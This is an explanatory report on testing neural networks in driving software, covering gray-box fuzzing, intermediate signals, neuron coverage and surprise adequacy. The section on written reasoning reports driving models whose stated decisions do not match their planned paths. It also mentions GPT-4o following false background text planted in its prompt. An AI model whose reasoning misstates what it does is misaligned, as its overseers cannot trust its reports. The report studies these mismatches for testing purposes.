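# Gray-box testing of neural networks in driving software: intermediate activations, driving-intention signals and feature attribution

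## What is gray-box testing, and which parts of driving software are neural networks?

Gray-box testing is software testing in which the tester knows part of how a program works inside. It lies between black-box testing, where the tester sees only the program's inputs and outputs, and white-box testing, where the tester has the full code. Carmakers use all three. Much of the software that drives a car now consists of neural networks, programs whose behavior comes from numbers set in training rather than from written instructions. A tester can read every one of those numbers, but few have a stated meaning, so gray-box testing a network differs from gray-box testing ordinary code.

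### Three kinds of testing in car development

Suppose a car approaches a red light behind another car. A black-box tester stages the scene on a track or in a simulator and checks that the car stops before the line without hitting the one ahead. A white-box tester finds the branch in the source code that handles red lights and writes a test that makes the program run it. A gray-box tester has partial information about the program instead of its code, such as a document listing the messages that pass between its parts. The tester can then stage the same scene and check that the camera software reported "red" before the planning software sent the command to brake.

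*Proposing an Information Management Framework for Efficient Testing Strategies of Automotive Integration* (2025), by researchers at Tsinghua and Peking universities, sorts the three kinds of testing by how much information each needs and matches them to stages of development. White-box testing is traditionally used for unit tests, which check one component on its own. Black-box testing is used for integration tests, which check that components work together, first within one system, then across the systems of a whole vehicle, and then when the user drives it on a real road. Not every function needs testing at all of those levels. Braking for a red light has to be tested beyond the lowest level, but file management doesn't, because neither the driver nor the weather affects it.

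Gray-box testing has spread into the integration stage as carmakers have learned more about how their components interact. They often lack the source code, which may belong to a supplier, but they can do gray-box testing with interface specifications and architecture documents. Black-box testing is still the norm for automated driving. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a survey of practitioners and researchers, reports a black-box usage rate of 60% for single modules and 90.24% for whole systems.

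### The loop of a gray-box fuzzer

The best-known gray-box method in conventional software is fuzzing, which means running a program repeatedly on generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for failures. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) calls a fuzzer gray-box if it obtains some information from inside the program but does not reason about everything the program does.

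Ghinami, Pontes Tresolavy and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Embedded Fuzzing with Peripheral-Accurate SystemC Virtual Prototypes*, ran such a fuzzer, AFL++, on software for small controllers. One of their target programs receives messages over CAN, the network that links a car's control units. Each message carries a ratio, which the program uses to set a timer, and the researchers had planted a divide-by-zero fault in it. The loop runs like this:

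1. The fuzzer takes a stored message, called a seed, and changes some of its bits.
2. It feeds the altered message to the program, which runs on a simulated chip.
3. Meanwhile the simulator notes which blocks of code execute. A block is a stretch of instructions with one way in and one way out.
4. If the message reached a block that no earlier message had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed. Otherwise the message goes in the bin.
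5. If the program crashed, the fuzzer reports the message. Then it starts again.

The loop works the same way whatever the ratio is used for. In another target program, the fuzzer needed about 60,000 runs, or ten minutes, to hit a planted memory fault. In the firmware of a drone and a robot, it found a fault that nobody had planted within 100 runs. A missing setting kept a timer routine from running, so the program waited for it forever.

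A list of the blocks that ran describes a program's state poorly, but collecting it takes very little computation. White-box fuzzers do more work per input. They treat the input as an unknown and solve for a value that sends the program down a chosen branch, a technique called symbolic execution. *SysFuSS* (Tharindu, Jayasena and Mishra, 2026) combined coverage-guided fuzzing with symbolic execution on firmware. It fuzzed until coverage stopped growing, then solved for the branches it had not reached. The tool detected 118 known vulnerabilities, of which existing fuzzers found 13.

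The loop relies on a test oracle, which is a way of deciding whether the result of a test is correct. For a fuzzer, checking whether the program crashed is usually enough. The loop also relies on different inputs running different code, as they do in ordinary programs. A typical neural network, however, carries out the same multiplications and additions for a red light as for an empty road, and only the numbers change. Testers of networks have therefore tried counting the units that reach a high value (neuron coverage) instead of the blocks of code that ran.

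### Modules and end-to-end models

Older driving software is a chain of modules. Perception turns camera, lidar and radar data into objects, lanes and traffic lights. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning computes a path and a speed, and control converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. At the red light, perception might output "traffic light, red, 60 meters" and "car, 35 meters, slowing", and every later module would work from those outputs.

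Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, is the usual example. *Moving Forward* (2024), a review of driving software and hardware, names two networks that Apollo can use to detect lanes and several more that predict the paths of other road users. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that Peng and colleagues counted 28 networks in the system. Some networks take the outputs of others as inputs, and ordinary code among them discards invalid results and corrects imperfect ones.

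Planners in such systems have mostly used hand-written rules, and Apollo's planner has states that a person can read. According to *SafePlanner* (2026), in each cycle the planner picks one of 14 named scenes, such as lane following or an unprotected right turn at a traffic light. A scene consists of stages, such as stopping or creeping, and each stage runs tasks that compute points on the path. To find out why the car slowed down, a tester can look up the scene and the stage.

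An end-to-end model uses one neural network, or several that engineers train as one, to turn raw sensor data into a plan or control commands. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, define such systems as "fully differentiable programs". Differentiable means, roughly, that one can calculate how a small change to any number inside the model would alter the output, so a single training process can adjust every part to improve the driving. The idea goes back to 1988, when a small network called ALVINN produced steering commands from a camera and a laser range finder. *MoDitector* (2025), a work on testing driving systems module by module, gives the driver-assistance system Openpilot as a current example. A pure end-to-end model need not explicitly label a traffic light as red before it outputs a command to brake.

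The industry has shifted away from modules because each has its own training goal, which may not match good driving, and because errors add up along the chain. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the company used to prefer modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but found it very difficult to write human values into code. In the same article, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, the robotaxi company, points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training and not an architecture. An end-to-end model can still have parts whose outputs people understand.

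Waymo's system is an example of this. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its components pass each other embeddings, which are lists of learned, unnamed numbers, and error signals run through the whole system in training. The system also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in readable form, and a separate onboard layer checks each path that the driving model proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives as the reason that it is hard to understand how a network that goes straight from pixels to steering reached a decision. The new Mercedes-Benz CLA combines the designs differently. Its NVIDIA software runs an end-to-end system for driving and a classical safety system in parallel.

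### At the red light, inside the network

A driving network consists of layers of units. The units in a layer compute side by side, and their results become inputs to later layers. In a common design, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights (numbers set by training), adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. For example, if a unit receives inputs of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5 as the car nears the light, and has weights of 1.5, −2 and 0.4 and a constant of −0.3, its activation is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. The next camera frame will change the inputs and probably the activation, but not the weights.

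A gradient measures how strongly one number responds to a small change in another. In this unit, the gradient of the activation with respect to the first input is 1.5, so raising that input by 0.01 raises the activation by 0.015. A tester can combine the gradients across all the layers to calculate how much the braking command would change if one pixel of the traffic light became slightly redder. Training uses the same arithmetic to calculate how the driving error responds to each weight, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

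Now suppose that the network brakes. For the car as a whole an oracle is easy to state, since the car has to stop before the line and must not touch the one in front. For the unit with the activation of 0.9 there is no such rule, because nobody specified what that unit should do at a red light. Even at the output the right answer can be unclear. The tester Yury Makedonov, whose talk 

CMCrossroads' *Testing AI-Based Systems* describes this as one of the two main difficulties in testing learned systems. The remedy it describes, also called gray-box, is to read the system's internal state directly.

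A correct stop at a red light also doesn't show why the car stopped. The network may have responded to the light or to the brake lights of the car ahead, which often appear together in recorded traffic. A network that responds only to the brake lights passes this test but fails when the driver ahead runs the light. Chen and colleagues describe this kind of problem as causal confusion, in which a network trained to imitate drivers relies on false correlations between parts of its input and the right action. A sound network and a faulty one behave the same until one cue appears without the other. The main reason to look inside a network is to tell them apart before then.

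How much a test can show also depends on whether the network's actions change what happens next. In an open-loop test, the tester plays back a recording of the approach to the light and compares the network's planned path with what the human driver did. This takes few resources and uses real sensor data. But if the network brakes too late, the next frame still shows the gap that the human driver kept, so the mistake never grows. Good driving can also score badly. Chen and colleagues note that merging now and merging a little later may both be fine, but only the recorded choice counts as right.

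In a closed-loop test, the car runs in a simulator and the network's actions change what happens next. If the network brakes late, for example, it then has to handle a smaller gap to the vehicle ahead. Waymo compares open-loop testing to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to you. Chen and colleagues recommend closed-loop testing where it is available, but add that simulator results do not necessarily carry over to the road.

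### Full access, partial understanding

A tester at the company that built a driving network can log every weight and activation, repeat a run, and change any number to see what happens. This is more access than most testers of conventional software have to a supplier's program, but the network's tester doesn't know what the numbers mean.

In early driving software, programmers chose the variables that represented a vehicle, such as its type, its speed and perhaps its turn signal. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that no such list of variables is sufficient for good driving. Waymo therefore lets training determine the representation. The article suggests that the result resembles a published Waymo method that describes each object by a list of learned numbers. Some of these would likely indicate whether the object is a fire truck or a stop sign, and others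 might encode the position of a pedestrian's head and arms. To use these numbers, a tester first has to find out what each one represents, and individual numbers may not have separate meanings.

This gap between access and understanding has led to inconsistent labels. Much of the literature calls tests based on activations "white-box", a practice that dates to *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced neuron coverage. *DeepXplore* described its method as the first efficient white-box testing framework for large deep-learning systems, and tested it on 15 networks with a total of 132,057 units. The label was reasonable because the method also computes gradients, which requires the complete network.

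Later works use other definitions of gray-box, which also differ from one another. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, count a measure as gray-box if it uses partial internal information without weights or gradients. By that definition, 73.4% of the coverage measures in their survey are gray-box and 13.9% are white-box. Yet *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) lists techniques that exploit gradients as a promising direction for gray-box testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, mention activations both as an example of the limited information a gray-box auditor may get and as part of a white-box auditor's full access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" only for investigators of AI incidents who have logs and prompts but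 nothing from inside the model. Manès and colleagues concede that the borders are not always clear even for ordinary fuzzers.

These definitions for AI systems are based on what the tester can access. The definition at the start of this section is based on what the tester knows, and by that definition a driving network is a gray box even to the engineers who trained it. A tester can read in conventional code what the red-light branch is supposed to do, but inspecting the network at a red light shows only activation values such as 0.9. From here on, this report therefore calls testing through activations gray-box testing, even where the original papers call it white-box.

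## Which intermediate signals do driving networks expose, and what can be tested on them?

An activation of 0.9 in a hidden unit has no stated meaning, but some other values inside a driving network do. Designers often add small output layers, known as heads, and train them to match labels such as "pedestrian" or "red light". A tester can compare a head's output with the actual scene, much as they would compare a message between software modules with its specification. However, the layers that plan the path may not use the information in the head's output.

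### What the heads put out

UniAD, an end-to-end driving model from 2023 that researchers still use for comparison, has several heads whose outputs another program can read. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, lists these outputs: the position of each nearby road user, a forecast of its movement over the next six seconds, and two bird's-eye-view maps, one showing which areas vehicles will occupy and the other showing where the road surface is drivable. UniAD's planner uses the internal features behind these outputs to produce six points, half a second apart, for the car to follow.

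Heads of this kind exist mainly to improve training. TransFuser, another end-to-end model, has one head that detects road users and one that labels the bird's-eye view. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) reports a planning score of 83.6 for TransFuser when trained with those labels and 82.6 without them.

Some planners generate many candidate paths and score each one. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) reports that the DrivoR model produces 64 candidates, from which a learned scorer picks one. *GGDriver* (2026) reports that the scorer in Hydra-MDP learned to imitate rule-based scores of driving quality. If the car runs a red light, a tester can check whether the rejected candidates included a stopping path and how close its score was to that of the chosen path.

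Other networks output a maneuver class, such as "stop" or "turn left". Vision-language-action models, which are driving networks built on language models, also output text. For example, NVIDIA's Alpamayo models generate a sentence of reasoning before each plan. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that begins "Nudge right due to the stopped truck".

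### Three meanings of "intention"

Engineers use "intention" to mean the route command, a predicted maneuver or a plan encoded in the activations. A tester who confuses these meanings can write a test that passes for the wrong reason.

The route command (left, right or straight) is an input from the navigation system, and the network may not follow it. Gao and colleagues tested six released driving models on 269 turns in simulators built from recordings of real drives. At T-junctions, they changed the command from left to right and kept everything else the same. The planned paths of UniAD and AutoVLA rotated by about 80 degrees, but WA-JEPA's rotated by less than one degree.

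The command reached WA-JEPA's planner. After the last planning layers, swapping it still changed the activations as much as a speed change of 1 m/s did. But swapping the command turned the plan by less than one degree, compared with 2.5 degrees for the speed change. A tester who had found the command in those activations could have wrongly concluded that the network was using it. Gao and colleagues trace the fault to training data in which the camera images already showed the turn. When they set the command to "straight" on 300 recorded turns, the plan still followed the turn on 279.

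DrivoR responds to the command mainly at low speed. Below 3 m/s, the command shifted its plan by 15 degrees or more on a quarter of steps. At the junctions where DrivoR missed its turn, which it reached at a median speed of 8.6 m/s, the command shifted the plan that much on only 1% of steps.

Maneuver classes and scored candidate paths are driving-intention signals because they indicate what the vehicle is about to do. A predicted maneuver is an output, and a tester should not expect it to match the route command. At a red light, for example, the route command may be "left" while the correct maneuver is "stop".

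The third meaning is a plan for which the designers built no separate output. A hidden layer's activations may already contain the coming turn, and a tester can look for it by training a linear probe (a simple classifier or regression) to predict the turn from those activations. The probe's result is the tester's interpretation, and the network itself may not use what the probe finds.

### Assertions for the red light

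Suppose a simulated car drives at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) toward a red light 60 meters away. The tester has removed the car in front, so only the light gives a reason to stop. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes 13.9² ÷ (2 × 3), or about 32 meters. The network therefore has to settle on stopping well before that point, say at 40 meters. The simulator supplies the true color of the light and the position of the stop line, and the tester writes one assertion for each signal:

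| Signal | Assertion | Where to look if this is the first to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | From 55 m on, the output includes a red light in at least 9 of 10 frames | Camera input and perception layers |
| Maneuver class | By 40 m, "stop" has the highest probability | Layers between perception and the maneuver head |
| Candidate paths | By 40 m, at least one candidate ends before the line | Path generator |
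| Path scores | By 40 m, the top-ranked candidate ends before the line | Scorer |
| Vehicle motion | The car stops before the line | Control software |

In a hypothetical test, the car drives through a red light. The log records a red light from 57 meters away and "stop" as the most likely maneuver from 46 meters. At 40 meters, the candidate paths include a stopping path, but it scores 0.47 and a path through the junction scores 0.52. The assertion on path scores is the first to fail, so the tester starts by examining the scorer. The test also needs a second run with a green light, which should reverse the results, because a network that always stops would pass the red-light run.

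Tolerances must be chosen carefully, because most small errors do no harm. *MoDitector* reports a preliminary experiment that added random noise to the outputs of a modular driving system in 100 scenes that the system normally handled. Shifting the predicted positions of other vehicles by up to 0.1 meters made the system fail in about 1% of runs, compared with 17% for shifts of up to 0.5 meters and 45% for shifts of up to 1 meter. An assertion that allowed no more than 0.1 meters of error would therefore flag many runs in which nothing goes wrong.

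This way of locating a fault also assumes that each signal feeds the next. In an end-to-end model, the detection head and the planner may instead branch from the same hidden layer. The detection head can then fail while the car stops correctly, or work while the car fails to stop.

### Steering tests toward one module

Modular driving software does have a chain of separate modules, but ordinary test generators still make it hard to find the faulty one because they look for crashes of any kind. *MoDitector* ran two such generators, AVFuzzer and BehAVExplor, for six hours on each of at most four basic traffic scenes (the paper's description leaves the exact number unclear). It could not attribute 47 of AVFuzzer's 98 crashes or 190 of BehAVExplor's 265 to a single module.

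*MoDitector* searches for crashes that a chosen module causes alone. After each simulated drive it computes an error for every module:

- For perception, it measures how well the detected boxes overlap the true ones, with more weight on nearby objects.
- For prediction, it compares each forecast with the path that the object really took. It first shifts the true path by perception's position error, so that this error does not count against prediction.
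- For planning, it checks whether the planned path runs through the forecast position of any detected object. A path that hits an object perception missed therefore counts as correct.
- For control, it compares the car's position and speed with the plan one time step earlier.

A crash counts only if the chosen module, and no other, exceeded its error tolerance in the half second before it. To find such crashes, the tool scores each scene. The score rises with the chosen module's error and falls with the other modules' average error and the distance to the nearest road user. The tool picks high-scoring scenes more often and alters them slightly, changing the weather and the speeds of other cars. For low-scoring scenes, it also draws new routes.

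The developers tested it on Pylot, an open-source modular driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The four scenes were a highway merge, a highway exit, and a left and a right turn at intersections without traffic lights. In three-hour runs, the tool found a total of 216.7 single-module crashes, averaged over three repeats. The best of three baselines, BehAVExplor, found 79.0, though its printed counts for the separate scenes add up to about 85. Because the tool targets one module per run, comparing the results for each module is fairer. It found 55.3 perception crashes against 18.3 for the best baseline, 75.3 against 25.3 for prediction, 71.7 against 34.3 for planning, and 14.3 against 7.0 for control.

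To check whether the method had blamed the right module, the developers reran each crash with that module's output corrected. This prevented 89.2% of the crashes blamed on perception and 89.3% of those blamed on prediction. It prevented every crash blamed on planning or control, but the correction for those modules was to brake immediately, which would avoid many crashes whichever module was at fault. The evidence is therefore good for perception and prediction but weak for planning and control. The method also needs modules with separate outputs, and its developers excluded end-to-end models.

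### Does the planner use the signal?

In an end-to-end model, a correct output from a head does not show that the planner acts on it. Look tested this by keeping UniAD's perception unchanged and replacing its planner with textbook planners, which compute a path by explicit rules from the detected objects, forecasts and road maps. They drove in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders camera images from recordings of real drives.

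In one scene, a car is stopped 20 meters ahead. UniAD's planner keeps going and hits it after four seconds, while the best textbook planner, using the same perception system, passes it on the left. Across 436 scenarios, UniAD's planner hit a car in 182. In 31 of those, the textbook planner completed the route, so the perception outputs held enough information to avoid the crash. In another 131, both planners hit a car. Look did not include runs with the true positions of the other cars, so it could not determine how much perception and planning each contributed to those crashes. Assertions on perception could therefore easily have missed at least a sixth of the crashes by UniAD's planner.

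In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), Li, Li and colleagues at Baidu removed signals from a driving model to see which ones mattered. They built a model whose planner receives bird's-eye-view features from cameras and lidar, along with named inputs such as obstacles and traffic lights. They then set one input at a time to zero, let the model drive in the CARLA simulator, and measured its driving score. This score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

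| Input set to zero | Driving score (95.30 with all inputs) |
|---|---|
| Detailed route | 20.64 |
| Target point | 32.64 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | 51.66 |
| Current speed | 88.61 |
| Previous speed | 93.92 |
| Map | 94.55 |
| Obstacles | 94.86 |
| Stop signs | 94.91 |
| Route command | 96.61 |

Removing the obstacle list lowered the planner's score by less than half a point, probably because the bird's-eye-view features also show the obstacles. When Li and colleagues masked parts of those features, the car hit more obstacles even though it still had the list. Testing only the list would therefore have checked a signal that this planner hardly needed.

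They also edited inputs during a drive. Changing the traffic-light input from green to red made the car brake before the stop line. This intervention, which is missing from the red-light table above, shows that the plan depends on the signal. Changing only the detailed route or only the target point had little effect, but changing both redirected the car, even into a lane going the wrong way. However, the simulator supplied all the named inputs. If a network had to produce them with its own heads, they would contain errors, and the planner might learn to rely on them less.

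### A planner that has to go through named concepts

Another answer is to build the planner so that it cannot bypass the signal. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) did this with CW-Net in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and tried it on a real car from the company Motional. The original planner scored 146 candidate paths by how closely each resembled human driving. CW-Net replaces the final scoring layer with two new ones and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The first new layer assigns probabilities to concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the second computes each path's score from the concept values alone.

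In simulation, CW-Net drove within 1% of the original planner on every measure. On average, it detected 77% of the cases where a concept applied, but only 23% of its detections were correct. Since the driving barely changed despite these errors, the concept values probably carry information beyond what their names describe, so a path score can depend on the "close to cyclist" value without depending on whether a cyclist is nearby.

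On a closed course, the car kept braking beside a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before each stop. When the team removed the cone, the car still braked at the same place, with a similar rise in that probability. In another case, the car stopped near a passenger pickup zone while the probability of "close to another vehicle" was high, and it moved off after the driver steered it away from the parked cars. That test used a variant in which the concepts ran alongside the planner and did not affect the path, so it shows only a correlation.

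In the third case, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the "close to cyclist" concept stayed below 1%, and the driver began to engage the system at lower speeds. A later analysis found that perception had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider. A separate rule-based system had stopped the car. Both the perception output and the car's behavior would have passed a test. The low concept value was a useful warning but not proof, because this concept hardly ever worked on recorded data either.

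Kenny and colleagues then showed videos of the three cases to 120 people online. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the concept explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first guess (3.37) than those who saw a generic explanation (5.46).

### Does written reasoning match the path?

Reasoning text such as "stop for the red light" looks like the easiest signal to check. Manalu and colleagues tested whether such text affects the path by editing the reasoning of four vision-language-action models while leaving the images unchanged. They compared each edit with a harmless paraphrase, since any change of wording might move the path slightly. They also blanked the cameras as a reference for the size of the effect.

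Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of its text. Rewriting its sentence to state a different decision moved the path an average of 0.64 meters more than paraphrasing it did, about a fifth of the 3.28-meter shift caused by blank cameras. AutoVLA and a model called ORION responded more when their text was deleted or replaced with filler than when its meaning was changed. For ORION, stating the opposite decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

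The researchers also checked whether unedited text matched the path that came with it. They took the scenes in which a model's text stated a move to the left or right and looked at which side the path ended on:

| Model | Scenes in which text and path agreed |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM data | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA data | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 |

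The Alpamayo results are no better than chance. Part of the mismatch may come from the measure, because a path nudged slightly to the right on a road that bends left still ends on the left. But nudges should still shift the typical endpoint, and for Alpamayo 1.5 the median endpoints of "left" and "right" paths were only 0.01 meters apart. Manalu and colleagues also removed objects from Alpamayo's camera images, and the text changed accordingly, but the path did not always follow the text. AutoVLA did well because its text and path usually match, but editing the text's meaning moves the path little, so the text does not have much influence on the path.

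Closed-loop tests also gave discouraging results. Only 9.5–17% of the sentences that Alpamayo 1.5 generated within 25 meters of a turn mentioned the turn. Gao and colleagues found that its plan kept the current speed after sentences about stopping, yielding or following, just as it did after sentences about going. The red-light test therefore cannot check for the word "stop" in the text instead of checking the planned path. The released version of AutoVLA wrote no reasoning in about 60,000 calls. Each time, it output a statement that the scene was straightforward, followed by the plan.

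In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models, ten of them made for driving, on questions about what causes a car's behavior. A typical question is whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the planned paths (r = −0.1). In one scene, they also replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with contradictory instructions, and the path did not change. Manalu and colleagues made their edits in hundreds of scenes and did find an effect, so their results are the better guide to how much the reasoning text affects the path.

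Older and more general models show the same gap. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly described a car as driving straight, but planned a path that followed false background text in its prompt. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) had people rate the reasoning of a leading driving model and found no clear link between the quality of the reasoning and the driving. To address this, the paper uses a second network to check for contradictions between observations, reasoning and actions, and turns the results into a training reward.

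Training for agreement may not be enough to make a model's stated directions reliable. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes Alpamayo-R1 as already having had this training, but Manalu and colleagues say the version they tested had only supervised training. If that version had in fact been trained for agreement, its stated directions were unreliable despite the training.

*Commit2Drive* (2026) uses the written decision to constrain the path. The planner receives the decision only as a code from a fixed table, without any hidden values from the language model. The system scored 78.50 on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, with a success rate of 55.91%, and its text and actions contradicted each other much less often. The planner also accepts decisions from hand-written rules without retraining, so a tester could enter "stop" on an empty road and check that the car stops.

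## Does neuron coverage show that a driving network has been tested enough?

Testers cannot write assertions for unlabeled hidden units, but they can measure neuron coverage, the share of units that the tests have activated. High coverage does not show that a driving network has been tested enough. Coverage does not measure whether the network drove correctly, and most studies that checked found that raising it does not reliably uncover more faults.

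### From lines of code to units

Safety standards for car software call for code coverage, which is useful because a test cannot reveal a fault in code it never runs. *DeepXplore* gives the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input is one particular number. Random tests will almost never include that number, but a coverage report will show that the branch it triggers has not run, so the tester can look for an input that reaches it.

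The same report is useless for a network. In most of the systems that *DeepXplore* examined, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the units. The tool therefore counts units:

neuron coverage = (units whose activation exceeds *t* on at least one test) ÷ (all units)

Here *t* is a threshold that the tester chooses. (The printed formula has "for all tests" where the algorithm counts a unit as soon as one test activates it.)

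Suppose a layer has four units, and a unit counts as covered once its activation exceeds 0.5 on any test image. A first road image produces activations of 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.0, which cover the first and third units, or 2 of 4. A second image produces 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.0, which adds the second unit and raises coverage to 3 of 4. Coverage is 75% whether the network steered correctly on both images or on neither. The fourth unit stayed at zero on both images. It may respond to something the tests lack, such as fog, or it may never respond to anything.

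The choice of threshold can change the figure enormously. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured the coverage of DAVE2, a steering network designed by NVIDIA, before altering any of its test images:

| Threshold | Neuron coverage of DAVE2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.11% |
| 0.2 | 13.32% |
| 0.5 | 2.45% |
| 0.75 | 0.72% |

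High neuron coverage can be too easy to reach when the activation threshold is low. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, cite experiments in which 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100%. They also found wrong behavior that appeared only after coverage had reached 100%, when a tester relying on coverage would have stopped.

### Two tools that search for inactive units

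*DeepXplore* used coverage to generate tests for three versions of DAVE2, a network that takes a camera image and outputs a steering angle. All three learned from the same recordings of human driving. The tool starts from an image on which the networks agree and picks one network at random. It then uses gradients to alter the image step by step to change the chosen network's output, keep the others' outputs the same, and activate a unit that has been inactive so far. To keep the images plausible, it may only change the brightness, cover part of the view with a rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens.

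The tool uses disagreement between networks as its test oracle. If one network steers left and the others steer right on the same image, at least one of them is probably wrong, and nobody has to label the image. In one example, a network steered left along a bend but turned right, toward the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. Across all the networks in the study, which also included image classifiers and malware detectors, the tool took about a second per disagreement, and its inputs reached 34.4% higher coverage than the same number of random inputs. This oracle misses any mistake that all the networks share, which is a risk when they learned from the same recordings.

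Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) replaced the second and third networks with a rule. Their tool, DeepTest, alters a road image in ways that should not affect the steering much, such as blur, rain, fog, a change of contrast or a small rotation. If the angle changes a lot anyway, the tool reports an error. A comparison of this kind between two runs of the same program is known as a metamorphic test. The tolerance is a multiple of the network's ordinary error:

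(human's angle − network's angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ × (mean squared error on the original images)

DeepTest also searches for combinations of alterations that raise coverage. It applies two at a time, and when a pair activates new units, it keeps the image and tries the same alterations again. With 100 starting images, the search raised coverage from 46% to 88% in the image-processing part of a network called Chauffeur, and from 25% to 51% in another network, Epoch.

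With λ set to 5, the tool reported 6,339 errors in three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public steering contest:

| How the tool altered the images | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple change | 152 | 129 | 49 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Combinations chosen by coverage | 89 | 65 | 666 |

Only the last row depends on neuron coverage, and it contains 13% of the errors. Rambo's errors in fog make up 65%. Tian and colleagues did not count the errors from an equal number of randomly chosen combinations, so their results can't show whether coverage helped the search. The totals also depend on the tolerance, λ. For simple changes, the tool reported 23,391 errors at λ = 1 and three at λ = 10.

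Retraining Epoch on rain and fog images cut its mean squared error in fog from 0.18 to 0.10 and slightly improved its performance on the original images.

Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors by eye and found 130 false alarms. But when Harel-Canada and colleagues later ran the public versions of both tools, many of the generated driving scenes came out completely white and kept their original steering labels, so a wrong steering angle on those images is not evidence of a fault.

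### Finer ways of counting

A single threshold discards most of the information about a unit's activation. DeepGauge, a set of criteria from 2018, uses the whole range of values instead. Its main criterion divides each unit's range into *k* sections and counts how many of them the tests reach (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*). For example, if each of the four units above ranged from 0 to 1 in training and *k* is 4, each section covers a quarter of that range. Across the two images, the first unit reaches one section (0.9 and 0.8 both fall in the top quarter), the second and third reach two each, and the fourth reaches one. The tests therefore reach 6 of 16 sections, or 37.5%, whereas plain neuron coverage was 75%. Two further criteria count activations outside the expected range, such as a value of 1.3, because these may indicate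 an unusual input. Another records which units are the most active in each layer.

These criteria still treat all units alike, although some affect the steering far more than others. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) first estimate how much each unit in a layer contributes to the output, using an attribution method called relevance propagation. Their tool, DeepImportance, keeps the most important units, groups the values each one took in training into a few clusters, and counts how many combinations of clusters the tests reach. With two important units and three clusters each, there are nine combinations, and two test images can cover at most two of them. Counting combinations is an improvement because it matters which units are active together. But each added unit multiplies the number of combinations, so the method can track only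 a few units at a time.

### Surprise adequacy and the cost of labels

Another measure, surprise adequacy, estimates how unusual a test is for the network by comparing the activations the test produces with those the training data produced. If they are far apart, the test is unlike the training data, and the network is more likely to make a mistake. Unlike the measures above, surprise adequacy gives a value for each image as well as for a set of tests.

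Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, applied it at Hyundai to a network that assigns every pixel of a road image to a class such as road, lane marking or vehicle. They measured surprise as a Mahalanobis distance, which is a distance from the average that takes the normal spread into account:

surprise = √((*a* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*a* − *μ*))

Here *a* is the list of activations for the new input, *μ* is the average list for training pixels of the same class, and *S* is a matrix that records how the activations vary and move together. Suppose two units average 0.8 and 0.2 on training pixels, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, and vary independently. A new pixel that produces 0.6 and 0.6 is two standard deviations from the average for both units, so its surprise is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. An earlier version compared each new pixel with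 all the stored training pixels. It gave nearly the same ranking but processed about 250 pixels a second, compared with 55,000 for this version.

Hyundai wanted to spend less on labeling images. Annotators color in every object in an image by hand, and several usually label the same image to catch mistakes. At Google's public prices, labeling one second of video cost roughly $300 to $600. If surprise predicts where the network fails, engineers can label only the surprising images and accept the network's own output for the rest.

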